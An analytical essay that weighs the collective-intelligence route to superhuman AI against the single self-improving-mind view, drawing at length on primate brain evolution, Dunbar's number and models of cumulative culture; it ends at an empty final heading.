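# Collective intelligence or a single self-improving mind as the route to superhuman AI

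## The social claim about intelligence and its rival

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that would think far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Researchers disagree about how it will arise. According to the *single-system view*, it will come from one AI system that repeatedly improves itself. According to the *social claim*, jumps in intelligence come from new kinds of groups that think together, not from better individual minds, so the next jump should come from large numbers of AI systems and people working together.

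Both camps speak of an *intelligence explosion*, growth in intelligence that feeds on itself and so speeds up, but they disagree about what grows. One answer is *individual hardware*, the abilities a single brain or trained model has on its own. The other is the *unit of cognition*, which is whatever does the thinking that solves a problem, whether a person, a group, an institution or a network of machines.

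### The argument from history

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) briefly stated the social claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*. All three belong to a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence. They argue against the idea of a "single, titanic mind" that improves itself to godlike intelligence, which they call "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

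Their argument begins with the premise that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one", which makes "human level" an odd yardstick for a machine. Anyone who takes an intelligence test relies on a language, a number system and concepts that other people worked out.

They argue that each earlier explosion was "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware" but the appearance of a new unit of cognition made of many members. They start with primates, whose intelligence rose with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, also known as *cumulative culture*: knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Writing and institutions such as law and bureaucracy turned social intelligence into lasting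 infrastructure that could coordinate people over longer spans than any participant could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, in a system that "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

AI comes next in the series. Large language models learn from the accumulated output of human communication, so Evans and colleagues describe them as a computational form of the cultural ratchet. They also observe that current reasoning models appear to generate arguments between several voices, which they call a "society of thought". *Agents*, AI models that use tools to work towards a goal over many steps, can already copy themselves, hand out subtasks and combine the results. Evans and colleagues conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems that include people, and that safety work needs roles,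 rules and mutual checks for AI systems as well as good training for each one. They warn that policies built around a single runaway mind may target a technology that never exists.

This is an argument by analogy, and the article gives each historical case only a sentence or two. Its conclusion that the next step will be plural and social depends on AI following the path of the earlier transitions. The four cases don't show that AI must follow that path, so "almost certainly" is stronger than the argument supports.

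The primate case also fits the thesis badly, and Agüera y Arcas, one of the three authors, has told the story differently elsewhere. *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, which he wrote with Manyika, describes a feedback loop in which people could form larger societies only by growing brains able to model one another, while bigger brains also made individuals smarter. In a Harvard talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he argued that human brains began to grow when people banded together. He also stressed how little a person can do alone: transplanting an organ or flying to the moon takes thousands of specialists. Both points may well be true. But if brains grew, individual hardware did get an upgrade, with social life as the cause, which is a different and more defensible thesis than the one in *Science*.

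### Good, Vinge and the machine that designs machines

The single-system view goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) said that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the standard version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it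 under control. The repeated process of AI doing the research that makes the next AI better is now called *recursive self-improvement*.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage at length and built a forecast on it. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike the social account, his explanation of past progress centres on the individual mind. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection because every trial has to happen in the world, whereas humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations faster still to make the next great jump. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) likewise says that human brains made complex social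 organisation possible, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Evans and colleagues look at the same history and put social organisation first.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats an argument from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how fast the loop could run, which he finds the most compelling. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines of human ability take over the research. The next doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the one after takes one year, then six months, then three. The waits add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, within which speed would in principle grow without limit. The argument's weak point is its assumption that each doubling requires the same amount of research. If each one requires twice as much as the last, every wait stays at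 two years. Hutter's list of obstacles, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, includes diminishing returns of this kind and a possible upper limit on intelligence.

The idea still has powerful supporters. In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that leading AI builders said their technology had reached the point where machines begin to speed up their own development.

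Even so, the early writers on the intelligence explosion were less attached to a single mind than their critics suggest. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected the machines to communicate with one another so as to act as one, an advantage over human committees, which are limited to speech. If the communication were close enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, and he thought the Internet might become superhuman before anything else did. Hutter goes further and assumes a society of interacting software agents that builds its own successors.

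So self-improvement and being a single mind are separate ideas, and a collective can improve itself. Suppose a thousand agents jointly design a better model and then run as a thousand copies of it. A group did the work, but the improvement was in each individual agent. Counting minds therefore can't settle the dispute, which depends on whether the gain comes from better members or from a better arrangement of unchanged members.

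### Speed, numbers and quality

Whether a group can be superintelligent depends partly on the definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) allowed that a superintelligence might be an ensemble of networked computers but ruled out companies and the scientific community. He argued that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

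Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to shape later debate, lets collectives in and distinguishes three forms:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. In the definition that the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces, its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system.
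- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, as people can do work that other animals cannot.

The dispute is between the last two. A collective does best on work that divides into parts its members can do at the same time. Bostrom argues that some problems can't be divided this way, because they involve many interlocking dependencies and offer no intermediate steps that can be checked independently. A loosely integrated collective cannot solve such problems piecemeal, however many members it has. They may require concepts too deep for any member to form. His possible examples include some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs, and he speculates that philosophy has progressed so slowly because the human cortex is poorly suited to it. Vinge had made a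 similar point about speed when he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of doggy living, and the same question applies to a collective of a thousand dogs.

If Bostrom is right, there is a limit to what collectives can achieve, but his argument has gaps, some of which he points out himself. He concedes that nobody can clearly see which problems are indivisible, so the size of that class is a conjecture. The limit also applies to *loosely* integrated collectives, and Good's remark about tight communication suggests that machines need not stay loosely integrated. Bostrom notes that a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a shared goal, would avoid the conflicts of purpose that slow human organisations down. He expects little from organisations in general, putting the yearly gain in humanity's total capacity at perhaps a couple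 of percent, but this is because their staff are people working at human pace, which would not be true of an organisation of AI agents.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains his distinction between direct and indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could in time create the others. A collective of ordinary minds might fail at an indivisible problem and still get it solved by inventing a mind that can solve it. That would partly vindicate both camps, since a society would have invented the individual mind that solved the problem.

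The same guide compares having more thinkers with having faster ones. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also have communication overhead, which a single fast mind avoids. The guide's one counterexample is the diversity of knowledge and approach that a group can hold, but it qualifies this because a single fast system could try different approaches in turn. Only experiments can show whether one system would vary its approach as much as a mixed group does.

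### What biologists mean by a major transition

Evans and colleagues take their model of history from evolutionary biology. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) observed that no theory predicts a steady rise in complexity, yet some lineages did become more complex. They proposed that this may have happened through a few major transitions, each of which changed how living things store and transmit information. In many of these transitions, units that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, simple cells merged into the complex cells of plants and animals, and these complex cells formed multicellular bodies.

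*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions that a cooperating group must meet to count as a new individual. The members must depend on each other so much that they can reproduce only as part of the group, and conflict within the group must be so slight that one can treat the whole as a single organism with a single interest. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions. Slime moulds and humans fail both. Slime mould cells can live apart for many generations and sometimes cheat when they gather.

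That verdict contradicts Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who write that "we are a superorganism" and ask how many city dwellers could survive alone in the woods. Few could, but depending on a civilisation for food is a weaker form of dependence than being unable to reproduce outside one particular group, and conflict within human societies is not negligible.

Human societies count as a major transition under a broader definition. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, keeps "societies with natural language" on his revised list because language is a new system for storing and passing on information and made large-scale cooperation among non-relatives possible. West and colleagues set language aside because they study only transitions that produce a new kind of individual. Proponents of the social claim can therefore cite biology for the idea that language was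 a turning point in how information travels, but they have much less biological support for the idea that a society is a new organism.

The social claim may not need the evolutionary analogy. A court or a firm can solve problems beyond any of its members, even though it doesn't reproduce as a unit and its members often quarrel. Without the analogy, the claim loses the suggestion that a law of nature makes life keep advancing by merging and that AI must be the next step.

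Two ideas from the theory remain useful. The first is Szathmáry's account of synergy, in which cooperation can evolve where several individuals together achieve something that the same number working alone could not. This is a stricter test than comparing the group with one individual. The second is his distinction, borrowed from the biologist David Queller, between *fraternal* transitions, in which like units join and later specialise, and *egalitarian* transitions, in which unlike units pool different skills. A group of copies of one AI model resembles a fraternal transition, and a team of people and AI systems resembles an egalitarian one. The two groups should face different problems. In nature, kinship limits conflict among like units, whereas unlike units need a fair share in reproduction.

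### Three claims and four questions

The case for a social route to superhuman AI runs three claims together:

1. Past gains in intelligence were social.
2. They were not gains in individual hardware.
3. The next gain will be social too.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and anyone who believes that group life drove the growth of brains must do so. The third does not follow even if the first two are true. Evolution changes brains slowly, a skull limits their size, and nobody can copy an expert's brain into a beginner, so organisation was the fast way for people to get smarter. But engineers can edit, enlarge and copy a model, including its skills, so organisation may not be the fast way for machines to get smarter.

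Evans and colleagues could reply that a model trained on human writing, which reasons by debating with itself, is already social. But if an inner debate makes one model a society, then a lone system that improved itself past human level would also count as evidence for the social claim, and no result could count against it. The claim is testable only if "social" is limited to groups whose members' abilities can be measured separately from the group's.

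Eight cases bear on the dispute. The four older ones are primate groups; language; writing and the early state; and modern markets, firms and scientific communities. The four recent ones are a Go program that learned without human games, reasoning models, *swarms* (many AI agents working in parallel on one task), and laboratories that automate their own research. The same four questions apply to each case.

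1. **What was the unit of cognition?** Without a clear boundary and identifiable members, the other questions have no answer.
2. **What could the unit do that no member could?** A fair test also compares it with the same number of members working separately. If the separate workers do as well once someone pools their results, the organisation added nothing.
3. **Did the members also improve?** If they did, some of the gain belongs to individual hardware, and the cause of the improvement matters. Someone who learns to read gains an ability without gaining a better brain, while a new round of training changes the AI model itself.
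4. **Did more members bring harder problems within reach, or only more work done?** A thousand clerks can add up a thousand columns of figures in the time one clerk takes for one, and none of them is any closer to inventing calculus. If larger groups solve kinds of problem that smaller groups never solve, given as much time as they like, the collective form can do at least some of what Bostrom reserves for quality. If larger groups only finish sooner, numbers are a substitute for speed.

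## Primates: group size and brain size

Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence "scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty". They cite the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, whose *social brain hypothesis* is that primates have large brains for their body size because they live in unusually complex societies. A monkey or ape needs to keep track of its relationships with allies, rivals and relatives, and of their relationships with each other. Most of the evidence concerns brain size, which is only a rough measure of intelligence.

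### How relationships could limit a group

Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, tested social explanations of the primate brain against ecological ones. He focused on the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its information processing. Species with a relatively large neocortex lived in larger groups, but he found no such link between neocortex size and the ecological variables. The sentence in *Science* is a fair summary of that result.

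Dunbar's explanation was that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can follow at once. A group that outgrows the limit becomes unstable and starts to break up. Large groups are made up of small cliques of animals that groom one another, and Dunbar's data suggested that the overload arises inside these cliques rather than from the total number of pairs in the group, which rises from 45 among ten animals to 1,225 among fifty. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, explains that the cliques matter because their members defend each other against harassment. Harassment gets worse as the group grows, so animals in larger groups spend more time grooming their allies.

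The 1993 paper also gives the regression equation from the 1992 study, fitted to the averages of 36 primate genera (a genus is a set of closely related species):

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ C

N is the mean group size and C is the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The equation accounts for about 76% of the variation between genera. In Dunbar's data, the neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the human brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, so C is about 4.1. The base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613, so log₁₀ N is 0.093 + 3.389 × 0.613 = 2.170, and N is about 148. This is the origin of *Dunbar's number*, the popular idea that a person can maintain stable relationships with about 150 people.

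Doubling C multiplies the predicted group size by more than ten. This makes the human figure uncertain, because the human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate. At a ratio of 2.7, near the top of the range for other primates, the equation predicts groups of about 36. Getting from there to 148 requires extrapolation, as Dunbar acknowledged, and he gave a 95% range of 100 to 231.

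He then looked for human groups of the predicted size among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. Their camps held 30 to 50 people and their tribes 500 to 2,500. Clans and villages fell in between, averaging 148.4 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. The match is striking, but the test was lenient because Dunbar asked only whether some level of grouping had the right size, so a society with several levels had several chances to match.

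### The dispute over Dunbar's number

In *‘Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the analysis with more species and with methods that account for shared ancestry. Their main estimates of human group size ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method and the brain measure. The error ranges were so wide that Lindenfors and colleagues called it futile to name any one number.

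Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar explains why his number still counts*, replied that his critics had used the wrong type of regression. He also cited more than a dozen brain-imaging studies in which people and monkeys with larger social networks had a larger default mode network, the brain circuit that he says manages relationships. His longer reply, *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, explains that ordinary regression assumes no error in the variable on the horizontal axis. Brain measurements do contain error, which makes the fitted line too flat and the human prediction too low. Dunbar adds that primates fall into several bands, each with a steeper line than the whole set, and that the line for apes and humans gives a human group size of 152.

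| Analysis | Data | Predicted human group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1993 | 36 genera | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, preferred model | 71 species | 69 | 4–292 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, lowest estimate | 71 species | 16 | 2–128 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, highest estimate | 71 species | 109 | 5–520 |
| Dunbar, later reply | Apes and humans | 152 | 100–228 |

Dunbar is right that a flattened line would underpredict for humans, but his own figure of 152 comes from a line that already includes humans, so it is hardly a prediction. His equation for apes alone gives about 140, which is still close, but it is based on four genera. He also prefers a narrower error range, which covers uncertainty about the average line but not the scatter of individual points around it. The wider range, which includes that scatter, is the relevant one because humans are a single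 species, and a single species can fall well off the line.

The social claim could hold even if the number 150 is wrong, but only if group life made primates more intelligent. Studies of diet challenge that premise.

### Fruit or company

Alex DeCasien began working on the question as a doctoral student, after noticing that two studies contradicted each other. Her account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, describes one study that found the largest brains in monogamous primates and another that found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both findings were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, and the studies had used different sets of species.

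DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, therefore assembled a much larger sample. It covered more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). They tested how well diet, group size, social system and mating system predicted brain size. They controlled for body size, because larger animals have larger brains, and for ancestry, because similarities between closely related species are not independent evidence. Diet predicted brain size, but the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

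DeCasien offers two explanations. The first is that fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a protective skin, so living on it may take more memory and skill than living on leaves. If so, the difficulty of the habitat did drive brain growth, contrary to the claim in *Science*. The second is that fruit is a richer food, which could help supply the energy a large brain needs. In that case, diet only made a larger brain possible, and something else must have made it useful.

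Dunbar takes the second view. He proposes that the need for larger groups selected for larger brains, which then selected for a better diet to feed them. A regression that treats diet and group size as rival causes of brain size would miss this sequence. He prefers path analysis, which estimates chains of effects, and reports that it supports his proposed order in several datasets.

He also accuses DeCasien and colleagues of implying that a cause can come after its effect, since an animal's brain stops growing before the animal joins adult society. This objection fails because their study compares species, whose brains evolved over millions of years, and Dunbar himself thinks that larger groups selected for larger brains over that period. His argument about food is better, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a correlation between diet and brain size no longer counts against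 it.

Other researchers have found the statistics unstable. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, found that results gained or lost statistical significance depending on the data and predictors used. In one set of analyses, the p-value for male group size ranged from 0.039, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05, to 0.78. Female group size stayed significant throughout, and fruit never reached significance.

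Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, argued that the usual methods wrongly assume that species adapt instantly to a new way of life. Their model of 128 species, which allows for slow adaptation, associates leaf-eating with smaller brains and more complex social systems with larger ones. Group size, diet and mating system together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. But group size itself had a slightly negative effect, probably because of lemurs and their relatives. Doubling it would shrink brains by 2.7% over the 73-million-year history of the primates. If this analysis is right, social life affected brain size, but group size is the wrong measure of social life.

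According to Dunbar's *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), brain growth is associated with the use of large groups as the main defence against predators, but substantial growth is possible only in species that switch to a diet with more fruit.

Even Dunbar's theory does not treat group size and habitat difficulty as alternative explanations for brain size, because predators are part of the habitat. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, define the theory as a two-step process in which animals solve an ecological problem by cooperating and need a big brain to manage the cooperation. A harder habitat can therefore be why a species needs larger groups.

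### Models of the human brain

The human brain tripled in size after the australopithecines, the early relatives of our genus. Comparisons between living primates may not explain why. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed larger groups, which would produce the same correlation between brain size and group size. The causes may also be specific to the human lineage.

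In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), González-Forero and Gardner built a mathematical model instead. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn and retain skills for obtaining more. She uses those skills on four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. They calculated which pattern of growth would evolve under each mix of challenges and compared the resulting adults with real ones.

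The simulation best matched modern humans when females faced 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. These percentages don't measure how much each type of challenge contributed to brain growth. In the best-fitting scenario, ecological challenges enlarged the brain and social ones reduced it. Cooperation reduced brain size because an individual could rely on her partner's skills instead of growing a bigger brain herself.

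This is evidence against a social cause, but it doesn't test Dunbar's mechanism directly, because skills in the model serve to obtain energy and holding a group together takes no brainpower. In the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) adds that the model covers only humans and leaves out cultural dynamics. Culture may matter a lot, because human-sized brains evolved in the model only if further learning still brought substantial benefits as skills increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that access to other people's accumulated skills could have sustained those benefits.

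*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses a later version of the model and finds that selection does not favour large brains directly. Large brains evolve because they are genetically linked to ovarian follicles that mature late, and that link arises under a challenging ecology and, apparently, cumulative culture. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. They hold survival constant and make fertility depend only on follicles, so a larger brain can't bring a direct advantage. The fit to fossils is also uneven. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, but by unrealistic routes in some cases. For example, the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams on the way.

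### A social cause and an individual upgrade

The rival theories differ on why brains grew, but in all of them individual brains did grow, which contradicts the statement that no earlier jump in intelligence was an upgrade to individual hardware. Dunbar attributes the growth to group life. His 1992 paper concludes that a species can move into a habitat that requires groups above its current limit only if it evolves a larger neocortex. DeCasien and colleagues attribute the growth to diet, and in González-Forero's model it was a by-product.

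A case would support that statement only if groups became more capable while their members' brains stayed the same size or shrank. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, cooperation shrinks brains, and they note a possible example in mole-rats. Naked mole-rats are the most specialised of these in cooperative breeding and have the smallest brains for their size. Primates, by contrast, evolved larger brains.

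It is also unclear whether a primate group is a unit of cognition. In Dunbar's account, the main benefit of a large group is protection. Forty baboons together can deter a leopard, which they couldn't do living apart, but they don't need to work anything out together to do it. Evans and colleagues offer no evidence that a large troop solves problems that a small one can't.

It is also unclear whether group life improved intelligence in general. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues tested 96 lemurs from six species in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013). Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the non-social one. Six species is a small sample, but the result is consistent with group life mainly rewarding social skill. The link between social life and brain size is inconsistent in other animals. *Social fish have larger brains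 and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) found it within a species of wild fish, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) found no such link in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

Even if living among others produces better individual minds, the single-system view could still be right. A developer could make one model more capable by training it in competition and cooperation with many others, then keep that model and discard the rest.

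## Language and cumulative culture

Modern humans left Africa about 60,000 years ago, and by about 12,000 years ago they lived in most of the world's major environments, from rainforest to frozen tundra. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, attribute this spread largely to new tools and new ways of organising society, and only partly to genetic adaptation. People became able to do far more over this period although their brains did not grow appreciably, so cumulative culture supports the social claim better than primate groups do.

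### The ratchet and the collective brain

In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), Tomasello describes a cultural ratchet that depends on two processes. Someone improves a tool or practice, and others copy the improvement accurately enough for the next inventor to build on it. Chimpanzees manage the first process, having invented ways to crack nuts and fish for termites. These habits spread within a community but rarely build on one another. Tomasello attributes this to chimpanzees' lack of the faithful imitation and teaching that would preserve an improvement.

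Language makes copying more accurate, because a teacher can point out a mistake, give a reason or describe a danger that isn't present. Languages may also improve as people pass them on. An efficient language keeps its predictable words short, and Muthukrishna and Henrich compared how well 11 European languages do this. Languages with more speakers did better. The correlation between efficiency and the logarithm of the number of speakers was 0.83, or 0.77 after they allowed for family relationships among the languages. They call the result preliminary, and 11 languages is a small sample.

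Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society whose members learn from one another a *collective brain*. They argue that an innovation doesn't need a genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. New ideas come from lucky accidents, combinations of existing ideas, and small improvements. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, who usually get the credit. The rate of innovation depends on how many people a learner can learn from, how accurately learners copy, and how much their copies differ. More contact isn't always better, because people who all copy the same few experts stop trying different things.

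Much of the evidence for this account of invention consists of famous examples, as Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge, and some of these examples also show individual skill. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber by accident when a sample touched a hot stove, but he already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber and understood what the accident meant.

The collective brain also makes its members more capable. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a Norwegian reform that lengthened compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Each extra year raised IQ scores by an estimated 3.7 points, a gain that, like learning to read, did not depend on a better brain.

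### How the number of learners limits skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models the ratchet mathematically. In the model, N people practise a skill such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Two effects then work against each other.

The first effect raises average skill. The gap between the best of N people and the average person widens as N grows. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The expected gap is then β ln N, where β measures how widely learners' results differ.

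The second effect lowers it, because most copies are worse than the original. The most likely copy falls short of the expert by an amount α. A few learners do better than the expert through luck or experiment, and these successes lift the average copy above the most likely one by 0.577β. Adding the pieces gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

Δz = β ln N − α + 0.577β = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

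Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 8, the threshold is e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. Skill rises by 0.87β per generation in a population of 4,000 learners and falls by 0.74β in a population of 800. The decline continues until people switch to something easier to copy.

The model meets the strict test, in which a group must outperform the same number of people working separately. Ten isolated groups of 800 learners all lose the skill, but if the same 8,000 people can learn from one another, their skill rises by 1.56β per generation. The connected learners are no cleverer, so the difference comes entirely from how many people each of them can learn from.

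The model also implies that a larger population can do more than reach the same skills sooner, because a small population never sustains the hardest skills, however many generations it has. But "hard" here means hard to copy, and the model doesn't show that a large society can solve a problem whose solution is too deep for any member to grasp. Bostrom reserved that ability for quality superintelligence.

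Individual minds matter in the model too, because α and β depend on the learner as well as on the skill. Population size enters only through its logarithm, so learners who copy a little better can make up for a much smaller society. For example, raising α/β from 8 to 9 raises the threshold from about 1,670 learners to 4,550. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. This is reasonable for comparing human groups, but it means the model cannot be used to estimate how much of the difference between humans and apes comes from their brains.

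### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there. Henrich estimates that about 800 of them could have been learning any given skill, after leaving out children and older people and counting only one sex, because men and women did different work.

The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Older Tasmanian sites suggest that part of this difference arose because the Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools meanwhile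 improved slightly. This fits the model, in which a shrinking population can lose hard skills while improving easy ones.

A cold climate does not explain the Tasmanians' simple toolkit. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived further south and had bows, barbed spears, nets, sewn capes and moccasins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

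Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, Tasmania contradicts the model, which predicts that the hardest skills are lost first.

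They also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. If everyone copied only a parent, population size would have no effect. A population that lost its most gifted members could also compensate by practising more.

Henrich, Boyd and seven co-authors replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper already covered learning from parents. If a fraction p of learning comes from the best practitioner and the rest from parents, the right-hand side of the equation is p times as large, so change is slower but the threshold stays the same. They also cite field studies in which children first learn from their parents and later copy someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, say that they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters.

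This answers the objection about parents well, but the one about bone points is harder to answer. Henrich and colleagues left the discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on one example. They do note that a simple tool can be part of a more complicated package. Henrich had suggested earlier that Tasmanians used some of the lost bone tools to make warm clothing, which would make the loss more serious than the points alone suggest.

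### Comparing many societies

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool each group used and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited crab trap can have 16. Islands with small populations had simpler tools.

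Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported a population effect. In four others, toolkit complexity was related only to environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues reply that this tally counts some very similar datasets three times and includes a paper with no empirical test. They also argue that the studies that found no population effect counted the wrong people, because the theory concerns everyone who shares information, and a small band that trades and marries widely may belong to a large pool of learners.

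The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody has records of who learned from whom in the past. The definition of effective population size is also unsettled. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* found that cultural exchange between groups raises one standard measure of it and leaves another unchanged. The definition of complexity matters too. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that population size has a much smaller effect in such models if complexity means how strongly a tool's parts depend on one another.

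The evidence is better for farmers and herders than for hunter-gatherers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 such groups. Collard and his co-authors on the 2016 critique of Henrich suggest that larger societies may have better tools because they have specialists, who practise one craft for longer. This would count against Henrich's mechanism but not against the social claim, since specialisation is a form of social organisation.

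### Experiments with groups and chains

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of counting learners. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. All groups saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely to stop making the net and lose the ability to make it.

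An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants who could look at one earlier plane made planes that flew further over the generations, but those who could look at two or four did not improve. The extra examples may have overloaded their working memory. Participants who worked alone improved about as much as those with one plane to copy, so trial and error may matter more than copying in this task. Muthukrishna and Henrich expect group size to matter little when a task is simple enough to work out alone. That may be true of making a paper plane but not of making a fishing net, though the distinction is more convincing when researchers draw it before the experiment.

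According to Henrich and colleagues, Adrian Bell estimated Henrich's α and β in a field study of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. The women's skill followed the Gumbel distribution, and the estimates implied that skill could decline if the instructors were not good enough. The technique had in fact died out on Tonga after European contact, and weavers were reconstructing it with the help of a tattered museum specimen.

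### Does culture improve through copying or through reasoning?

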